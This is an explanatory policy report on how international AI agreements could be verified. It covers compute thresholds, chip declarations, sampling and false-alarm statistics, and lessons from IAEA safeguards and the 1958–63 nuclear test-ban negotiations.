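# Inspection and transparency in international AI agreements: verifying compliance and detecting covert development

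## What a verified AI agreement would have to check

An international agreement on AI is a commitment by states to limit, license or slow the development of advanced AI systems. Proposals for one have multiplied since 2023, driven by mostly the same fears: that capable models will help terrorists make biological weapons, that states will use them to attack each other's computer networks, and that developers will lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves. Verification is how one party gains evidence that another is keeping the rules. Nuclear treaties have used it for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities across the world. As of December 2026, rival states have signed no AI agreement with inspections, so the evidence on whether one could work comes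 from proposals, prototypes, measurements of the chip and data-center industry, and the record of earlier arms treaties.

### Why rivals may refuse a restraint they both want

Two states may race to build the most capable AI even if each thinks the race is dangerous and would rather see both slow down than both race. A state that slows down alone loses ground to its rival, and it may not gain much safety, because an uncontrolled system built abroad can do damage everywhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that states may accept limits on their own AI only if they can check that others accept them too.

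Suppose each of two states scores 3 points if both hold back, 2 if it races while the other holds back, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Mutual restraint is then the best outcome for both. Let p be one state's estimate of the probability that the other will hold back. Restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth p + 1, so restraint is the better choice only when p is above one half. Now suppose holding back alone scores −4 instead of 0, because the state expects its rival to gain a decisive military lead. Restraint is then worth 3p − 4(1 − p), and p has to exceed five sixths. The state values mutual restraint as much as before, but it needs much stronger evidence that its rival will hold back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and verification is a way of raising p. If a state would gain more by racing while its rival holds back than by holding back too, evidence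 of the rival's restraint won't be enough to keep it in compliance, and the agreement also needs penalties.

There are signs of this reasoning in real politics. Baker and colleagues report that technology lobbyists in Washington argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China, and senior legislators from both parties then opposed prominent safety proposals. Chinese officials backed away from stricter rules during a debate in which some called failure to develop the greatest threat to security. This evidence is suggestive at best, because legislators have many domestic reasons to dislike regulation and can use a foreign rival as an excuse.

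People often confuse verification with monitoring and enforcement. Monitoring means gathering data, such as satellite images, power readings or chip logs. Verification adds a judgement on whether the data fit what a party has declared and what the rules allow. Enforcement is what the other parties do about a breach. The IAEA verifies compliance but leaves enforcement to states, to which it refers apparent violations, mainly by reporting them to the UN Security Council. These functions would be harder to separate for AI. A chip that blocks unlicensed work both verifies and enforces, and a list of data-center locations is as useful for bombing the sites as for inspecting them. Inspectors may also never see a breach, because a guilty party can refuse them entry. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that an agreement could define refusal as a violation in its own right.

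### Why most proposals count chips

Developers train a modern AI model by using chips to process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Running the finished model to answer users' prompts is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the computing capacity of mostly specialised AI chips. The unit of compute is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Analysts measure a training run in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Because data centers hold chips of many makes and ages, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training.

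Multiplication links these quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 3.5 × 10^22 operations a day. They reach 10^24 FLOP in a month and 10^25 in a little under ten months. To reach 10^27 in the same ten months, a developer needs 100,000 H100s. Every 10,000 H100-equivalents need roughly 10 megawatts of electricity.

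Chips are easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. Algorithms and data matter as much as hardware, but they fit on a small drive. Heavy electricity use is hard to hide, but smelters, hospitals and paper mills use electricity too. AI chips are physical and expensive, they have few other uses, and frontier development takes thousands of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason they think the treaty they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* could be verified. New AI chips also pass through only a handful of factories before anyone can hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that one Dutch company, ASML,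 builds the lithography machines.

Testing only the AI products that companies sell, instead of inspecting hardware, would miss everything a developer keeps to itself, including a disinformation operation, a system for cyberattacks or a model that only its own researchers use. A dishonest developer might also recognise the testers and give them a less dangerous model. The proposals therefore focus on chips, although compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do.

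### The claims an inspectorate would have to check

The framework of Baker and colleagues begins with declarations. AI companies and cloud providers would report, under strong protection of their secrets, which large clusters of chips they own and what they use them for, including model weights, training data and code. The inspectorate then has to satisfy itself of four claims:

- **Declared work is what the operator says it is.** An operator might report a month of inference for customers when its chips spent the month training a new model.
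- **Declared work obeys the rules.** An operator might truthfully report its training data and hope nobody notices the prohibited biological sequences in it, or openly run a model that lacks a required approval.
- **Known data centers do no unreported work.** An operator with 10,000 chips might account for the activity of 7,000.
- **No hidden clusters exist.** A covert project might occupy a building that appears in no declaration, a sealed-off part of a known data center, or many small sites under a single controller.

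If all four claims are true, no large-scale violation can have taken place, because any use of chips is either declared or undeclared, and undeclared use happens at either a known cluster or an unknown one. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months at 40% of their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and many of the framework's methods are less effective well below that scale.

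A verification regime is about as good as its weakest check, because a careful cheater will look for it. Suppose inspectors would catch false reports, forbidden workloads and unreported use with 90% probability each, but a hidden site with only 20%. A party that wants to cheat will build the hidden site and face a 20% chance of being caught, even if the other probabilities rise to 99%. Baker and colleagues qualify this by noting that a hidden site may be so expensive that the cheater accepts a riskier route, and that a patient cheater may split a violation between a declared data center and somewhere else so that neither half exceeds the limit. They suggest guarding against splitting with a buffer, such as setting the limit within each check at half the overall limit. How high the lowest detection probability has to be depends as much on the speed and stakes of AI development as on inspection.

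Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, divided the same problem differently in July 2026. Their three sub-problems are preventing chips from "escaping" a control regime, preventing parties from acquiring new chips outside it, and detecting capacity that is already hidden. The first covers the first three claims above, which all concern chips the inspectorate already knows about. The other two divide the fourth claim by the age of the chips, since new chips can be followed from the factory but old ones have to be found. This division is useful because, if every new chip goes straight into a monitored site, inspectors only need to search for hidden chips once, at the start of the agreement, and the hidden stock will age without growing.

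The two schemes also have different goals. Koopmanschap and Barten want to stop violations, so their control regime includes cutting the power to a data center that inspectors cannot clear, while Baker and colleagues aim only to detect violations and leave the response to states. However, Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would check each other's policing of their own companies, which is most of the difficulty for rival powers. They expect the search for hidden capacity, one of their three sub-problems, to fail first as the regulated amount of compute shrinks.

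### What the main proposals would forbid

That quantity is the compute threshold, above which an agreement forbids an activity or requires parties to declare it and accept monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical thresholds in four. One is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The remaining four, including the one by Baker and colleagues, cover verification methods and leave the number to negotiators.

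| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training needs approval or a licence above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s), ban above 10^19 (about 10,000) |
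| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s), ban above 10^20 (about 100,000) |

The proposed bans on training set compute ceilings that differ by a factor of a thousand, which affects what inspectors would have to look for. Scher and colleagues quote a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. At that price, a developer could break their ceiling in a month with some $30 million of chips drawing about one megawatt, so inspectors would be looking for an ordinary commercial building. To break Miotti's or Aguirre's ceiling within a year, the developer would need around $3 billion of chips and something like 100 megawatts, so inspectors would be looking for an industrial complex.

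Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms keep raising what a developer can get from a fixed amount of compute. For post-training, the further training of an existing model, they set a tighter ban at 10^23 FLOP. They also limit unmonitored sites to 16 chips, which makes a single cluster too slow to matter much, unless somebody links many of them. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which training needs approval, and about five years to reach the forbidden 10^24.

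That caution makes the treaty more intrusive. By the estimates in their paper, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released the same year for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10^24. The treaty would let people keep using such models but would forbid anyone to train another on that scale, and it would bring university clusters under inspection. Miotti and Aguirre set their bans at much higher levels and rely on licences to regulate training below them, so their schemes depend on officials being able to tell a safe training run from a dangerous one. Miotti's scheme also requires a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, however much compute they use.

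Besides setting a ceiling on FLOP, an agreement could require developers to test each frontier model for its usefulness to weapons builders before deploying it widely, or to keep certain data out of training. Inspectors can check a ceiling mostly by counting, but to check a testing rule they need to know which model ran on the chips and whether it is the one the developer submitted for tests. Baker and colleagues warn that proving a party kept a technical rule does not prove that the rule made anybody safer, which applies to every row of the table. Scher and colleagues would go beyond compute and outlaw some kinds of AI research, which inspectors cannot detect by counting chips.

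### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have so far only held talks on AI, which go back to the May 2026 summit in Beijing between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced a dialogue as a formal result, while Washington at first issued no such statement. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. The American side also kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although those controls were what Beijing most wanted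 to reopen. It would be hard to run a regime that counts chips without discussing who may buy them.

Xi's state visit to Washington later that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", which gives an inspector nothing to check.

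The agenda widened a little in November. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. The incident channel was still under development on 12 November. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on guardrails, days after the United States had tightened its chip export rules again. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked that the technology stay under human control. Both accounts may be accurate, since the content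 of the guardrails has not been published and they therefore do not bind either government.

The most specific commitment from Shenzhen concerns weapons. On 20 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Eight days later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The commitment would be very hard to verify because, from outside, a missile battery looks the same whether an officer or a program gives the order.

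People inside the AI industry have pressed for something easier to verify. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the newsletter amodo, identifies those tools with verification technology, which would let the two countries slow down without naively trusting each other. In November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His outline includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger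 model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his outline is for domestic law, but it is relevant to an international agreement because a government can show foreign inspectors little if it cannot monitor its own laboratories.

Researchers from the United States and China have begun to work on the problem together. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It examines how to turn the aims of AI governance into concrete, checkable claims, and discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take more research, more testing and the involvement of public authorities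 and industry.

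## How large, how fast and how sure detection must be

No inspectorate can find every violation, so the parties to an agreement have to decide beforehand how small a violation inspectors must be able to find, how soon, and with what probability. Failing to meet one of these requirements can undermine the value of meeting the other two. For example, if inspectors are certain to discover a forbidden training run, but only a year after it ends, it is too late for anyone to stop it.

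American officials have long used a rule of this kind, the Baker-Nitze test, named after Secretary of State James Baker and the arms negotiator Paul Nitze. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* explains that verification passes the test if a party can detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. The test does not require certainty, and it does not specify which violations are significant or how long a response takes.

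### How the IAEA sets its goals

The IAEA has set figures for all three requirements for nuclear material. It measures size in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The agency sets the detection time by estimating how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. It assumes the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the processes and assembled everything else the weapon needs. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary*, and the detection goals from the 2001 edition.

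| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals follow the conversion times only loosely. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have its weapon parts about three weeks before the month was up. The 2001 edition also allows longer goals, and therefore less work at declared sites, in a state where the agency has concluded that no undeclared material or activities exist.

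The agency plans its sampling around fixed probabilities of detection. In 2001 these were 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"), and the 2022 edition adds a middle level of 50%. Even at 20%, repeated checks can make detection likely. If a state cheats for a year under independent monthly checks, its chance of escaping them all is 0.8^12, or about 7%. The agency also limits how often its statistics may wrongly suggest that material is missing. The 2001 edition puts this false-alarm probability at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as a typical value.

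### How long a hidden site needs

For AI, the compute threshold corresponds to the significant quantity, and the time a hidden site needs to reach it corresponds to the conversion time. Dividing the threshold by the site's speed gives that time. The table assumes, as before, that each H100-equivalent performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Threshold | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
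|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

If the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, no schedule of visits is enough for the site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts. The training run may finish before an analyst has compared two satellite images, so inspectors would have to find the site before it was switched on. An agreement with a ceiling this low therefore has to ban unmonitored clusters as well as training runs above the ceiling, as the treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does with its limit of 16 chips. The violation then begins when the chips leave monitoring, which may be months before training starts.

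With a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, the site needs 29 days to reach it, almost exactly the IAEA's one-month detection goal for separated plutonium. But the IAEA's month covers only detection. If the other parties need two weeks to confirm a suspicion and act on it, inspectors have only two weeks to find the site and would have to watch more or less continuously. With a ceiling of 10^26, the site needs 290 days. Even if confirmation and response take 90 days, inspectors have 200 days to search, and a thorough search every quarter might be enough. At 10^27 the site would need eight years, and by then its chips would be badly out of date. A serious cheater would build a site ten times larger and finish in 290 days, so inspectors could concentrate on finding sites of around 100 megawatts.

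The length of a training run also affects how sure detection can be. Suppose inspectors search once a month and each search has a 20% chance of finding the 10,000-chip site. A run of 10^26 FLOP lasts through nine searches, so inspectors have an 87% chance of finding it. A run of 10^25 FLOP lasts through about one search, so the chance is roughly 20%. A run of 10^24 FLOP usually falls between two searches and has about a 2% chance of being found. A cheater can also choose a smaller site, which is harder to spot but makes the run take longer, giving inspectors more time.

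Late discovery is worse for AI than for plutonium, because inspectors may still be able to recover stolen plutonium, while anyone can copy a finished model's weights. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), by the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, makes this point about an imagined agreement between the United States and China that would require each side to declare large training runs in advance. If the regime detects a secret run only after the model exists and copies have spread, Daley argues, it has supplied information but no warning. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

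The IAEA's significant quantities were the same in 2022 as in 2001 because the physics of a bomb has not changed, but a compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the compute that a dangerous capability requires by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The 10,000-chip site could then train it in 32 days instead of 290. If negotiators kept the old ceiling, the agreement would permit models with the capability they had meant to forbid. Lowering the ceiling to match would address this, but inspectors would have only a ninth of the time to detect a prohibited training run before it finished.

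### How many items inspectors have to check

Inspectors at a declared site cannot check everything, but they can check a random sample of the operator's chip or workload records. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests hardware inventories for data centers, modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that states give the IAEA. She considers this hardly feasible until a central body has the power to demand such inventories.

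Suppose a fraction f of the entries are false. An entry picked at random is then genuine with probability 1 − f. If the inspector picks n entries from a long list, all of them are genuine with probability (1 − f)^n, so the inspector finds at least one false entry with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of entries are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the probability that all 300 miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A 90% chance takes 230 checks, and an even chance takes 69. When the fraction of false entries, f, is small, a 95% chance takes about 3/f checks.

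The number of checks needed does not depend on the length of the list. Three hundred checks work as well on a million entries as on fifty thousand, provided that 1% are false in both cases. But a run of a given size is a smaller share of the work at a larger data center, so finding it takes more checks. If a declared site has 100,000 H100-equivalents and its operator logs what every chip did each day, the log has 36.5 million entries a year. To disguise a run of 10^26 FLOP, the operator would have to falsify 8% of them, and 37 checks would give a 95% chance of finding a false one. For the same chance, a run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes up 0.8% of the entries, needs about 380 checks, and a run of 10^24 needs about 3,800. Lowering the threshold tenfold therefore requires about ten times as many checks.

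On a short list, each check also removes an item from those still to be checked, so inspectors need somewhat fewer. The IAEA's formula allows for this:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β the probability of failure that the agency accepts, and D the number of items a cheater would have to falsify to obtain a significant quantity. If a store holds 1,000 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a cheater needs to empty only four. For a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four, inspectors have to check 438 containers, whereas the simpler formula gives 575.

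Both formulas assume that a check always exposes a false item. If it works only half the time, 300 checks of the log with 1% false entries have a 78% chance of exposing at least one, and it takes about 600 to get back to 95%. The operator must also commit to the records before learning which ones the inspectors will pick, because an operator who can predict the sample will make sure those entries are true.

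### Why most alarms would be false

Checks can also accuse the innocent, and when violations are rare, they mostly will. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. Say there are 1,000 and one of them is running a forbidden project. A remote test flags a guilty site with 90% probability and an innocent one with 1% probability, which are the IAEA's own figures. On average it produces 0.9 true alarms and 10 false ones, so an alarm has about an 8% chance of being real. In general, if a share p of sites are guilty, d is the probability of flagging a guilty site and a that of flagging an innocent one,

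share of alarms that are real = d × p ÷ (d × p + a × (1 − p))

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, fewer than 2% of alarms are real. With a rate of 1%, 8% are real, and a test that caught every violator would raise that only to 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it from 8% to 47%. The problem is worse for smaller sites because there are more of them. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 H100-equivalents. With one violator among 20,000 sites, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 200 false alarms and at most one real one.

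The usual remedy is a second test of a different kind. Suppose inspectors visit each of the eleven or so sites that the remote test flags, and the visits have the same error rates as the test but their errors are independent of the test's. After the visits, 89% of the remaining accusations are correct. However, the regime now catches the violator 81% of the time instead of 90%, and ten innocent operators have been inspected. An agreement that allowed only three visits a year would leave most of the alarms unexamined.

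### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Americans and Soviets spent years arguing over how many on-site inspections to allow. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, and sometimes only an on-site inspection could tell which it was. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, trace how the number of inspections the United States demanded followed the number of Soviet earthquakes that seismologists expected to leave unidentified. In 1960 the United States wanted to inspect 30% of these unidentified events, which it took to mean 20 inspections a year. Better data then reduced the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, of which 10 to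 15 would remain unidentified. By late 1962 the United States was asking for eight to ten inspections.

The Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections under a test ban in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. Khrushchev accepted inspections again in a letter of 19 December 1962, but two or three at most, as the Arms Control Association recounts. Kennedy replied that the United States had come down from between twelve and twenty and had hoped the Soviet Union would make a similar move.

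In talks on 16 January 1963, the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko asked exactly how the number of inspections depended on the number of seismic stations, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, doubted that there was an exact quantitative relationship and said that political judgements also played a part. Fedorenko replied that the Americans had halved their quota and that this proved the old one had no foundation. Foster also objected to three inspections a year on practical grounds. The United States would have to save one until nearly the end of each year in case something suspicious happened in December, so it would effectively have only two.

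The United States soon lowered its proposal to seven. Its delegate presented this number to the ENDC, the disarmament committee in Geneva, as a move towards the Soviet position and a sign of US interest in a ban, rather than as a result of seismology.

Four more visits would have made detection more likely. Suppose twelve earthquakes a year stay unidentified, the Soviet Union hides one test among them, inspectors choose events at random, and every visit to a test site exposes the test. Three visits find the test with a probability of 23%, and seven with a probability of 54%. If the Soviet Union hides four tests, which is closer to what a weapons programme needs, the probabilities of finding at least one are 61% and 93%. Whether a 61% risk of exposure would have deterred Khrushchev depended on how much he stood to lose from exposure, which this calculation does not measure.

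Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, tried to find a way around Khrushchev's limit of three visits. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he pointed out that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote places with little of military interest. Khrushchev could keep his three visits for the whole country and grant two more for the Kuriles alone. Wiesner thought this would deter about as well as five visits anywhere. He also suggested five-year quotas with a yearly maximum, so that the Americans could make seven visits in one suspicious year. In April 1963 the United States and Britain reportedly offered about 30 visits over seven years, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

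Nothing came of these ideas. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the negotiators removed the need for inspections by leaving out underground tests (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 tests underground.

### Who decides what is adequate

Daley applies to AI a lesson from this history, drawing on Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who has studied the test-ban negotiations. On this view, technical evidence limits what a regime can detect, but "adequate" verification is a political settlement about how much of the remaining risk to accept. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) found that states agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want the treaty and think workable checks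 will not cost too much. Opponents of the treaty make the difficulties worse to block it.

Much of the record fits the view that politics shaped the test-ban talks. Foster admitted to the other side that politics played a role. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed. Richards and Zavales doubt that enough of Congress would have supported a comprehensive ban even if the two governments had agreed on a number. They also show that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, yet governments did not agree on the text of a comprehensive ban until 1996. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later test-ban talks, blames the delay mainly on several American administrations that did not want to stop testing.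 It argues that their supporters misrepresented the uncertainties of monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw.

But the claim makes the technical side sound more settled than it was. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. With 100 such earthquakes and one hidden test, seven visits have a 7% chance of finding the test and three visits have a 3% chance, so both quotas are nearly worthless. With no such earthquakes, one visit is enough. The error in the earthquake count therefore mattered far more than the difference between three visits and seven. The politicians were deciding how much risk to accept based on their experts' badly wrong estimate of it, and better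 seismology would have helped them more than a better compromise on the number of visits.

Theoretical ways to cheat caused similar trouble. Also in 1959, the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a state could muffle an explosion by a factor of as much as 300 by setting off the bomb in a large enough cavity. A government panel thought a factor of ten more likely. When the United States planned such a cavity for its own test, it had spent more than the budgeted $3.2 million by 1965 without starting construction, even though it didn't have to keep the work secret. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, with opponents treating every conceivable way to cheat, such as spreading a training run over many firms, as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. Some of these objections will expose real defects, but others will be what Daley calls "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

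The time-to-threshold figures show that periodic inspection would fail under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP if cheaters could assemble 10,000 chips unseen, whatever level of risk the parties accepted. Under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, the parties would have a political choice. They might accept a 50% chance of detection within 200 days or insist on 90% within 100, depending on how severely they would punish a violation and how much access they would give foreign inspectors. Gallagher's claim therefore holds better for high ceilings than for low ones, although the choice of ceiling is also political.

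To keep that choice honest, Daley proposes that both sides test monitoring methods together before their positions harden, using threat models agreed in advance, independent replication and stated margins of error. The Group of Scientific Experts did similar work for the 1996 test ban treaty, developing and testing much of its monitoring system, but took two decades. AI negotiators have less time, because a limit on AI will become harder to verify each year unless monitoring improves faster than training methods do. Delay made a test ban easier to verify, since seismologists were getting better at detecting explosions while the minimum useful size of an explosion stayed roughly the same.

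## Declarations and the counting of chips

Inspectors need a list from which to draw random samples, and only the parties can supply it. Even the least demanding agreement therefore starts with declarations. To be workable, these must cover at least about six items.

| Item | What others can conclude from it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of AI chips, by model | The most compute the party could put into one project | The party's total capacity, and how far behind it is |
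| Sites | Where to look, and that any large cluster elsewhere is a breach | Targets for spies, saboteurs and missiles |
| Owners | Who has to answer for missing chips | Commercial relationships |
| Planned training runs above the threshold | When to watch a site, and how long the run should take | When a rival's next model is due, and its scale |
| Evaluation results | Whether a model has reached a capability that the agreement restricts | What the party's best model can do, including in an attack |
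| Serious incidents | Which failures to guard against | Weaknesses that somebody else could exploit |

The companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a running estimate by a research institute, OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they train and run their models on. OpenAI mostly rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. A declaration of chip owners would therefore leave out two of the developers a rival most wants to watch, unless it also named the main users of each cluster.

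Advance notice of a training run is useful because outsiders can check it against how long the run takes. Suppose a developer announces a run of 10^26 FLOP on 50,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips need 58 days. If they are still training after 116 days, they have either done twice the declared work or run at half the expected speed, and the developer has to explain which. A rival learns from the notice how large the next model will be and roughly when to expect it, but nothing about the algorithms or the data.

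*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, calls for much more openness. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the plan, lists its hardware rules. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would all register with their government and submit to inspections, and buyers would need further permission to resell. Data centers that train AI would also enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database. These rules go only a little beyond the six items. But the AI Futures Project would prefer to open up the research as well, so that outsiders could see almost all experiments and training runs and the algorithms behind them.

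Publishing research would help with a problem that notice of large runs can't solve. As algorithms improve, a party that sees only the size of its rival's runs has to guess how much capability each FLOP now yields. If it could read the research, it would know and could ask for a lower threshold in time. However, companies would have to give up their most valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. A covert project could also use the published methods to reduce the number of chips it needs. Advance notice is the more realistic start for two governments that so far have only a dialogue. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends that the US government use this dialogue to prepare verification measures and develop joint guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth.

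### What developers already have to report

Existing laws cover models and incidents much better than hardware. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also document the compute it used, test the model and report serious incidents.

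California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Large developers above it must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and must notify the state's emergency services office of critical safety incidents within 15 days. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to file their algorithms and pass a security assessment if they offer the public a service that could sway opinion. The rules don't cover models that companies keep for their own use.

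None of these laws requires a company to list its chips. The United States came closest with an October 2023 executive order that required companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Companies' public disclosures fill part of the gap. Leading developers usually publish some evaluation results when they release a model, though they choose which ones. Chip makers report revenue to investors, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines these reports with analysts' estimates and press coverage to work out how many chips each designer has sold. In most of its 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Most confidential filings, apart from American developers' reports to the EU, go to a company's own government, so a rival state sees only what becomes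 public.

### Why a declaration alone proves little

An honest party and a cheating party can file the same declaration, so the declaration alone gives a rival no reason to think it more likely that the other side is showing restraint. Scher and colleagues expect any voluntary scheme to fail for this reason, because China would assume that the United States was hiding chips, and vice versa. Their proposed treaty would require reporting and have the reports checked against supply-chain records, intelligence and inspections.

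Declarations are still useful because other evidence can contradict them. Without a declaration, a satellite image of an unfamiliar data center does not prove a violation. But if a party has filed a list of sites that it calls complete, leaving that site off is itself a violation, and the accuser doesn't have to show what the chips inside are used for.

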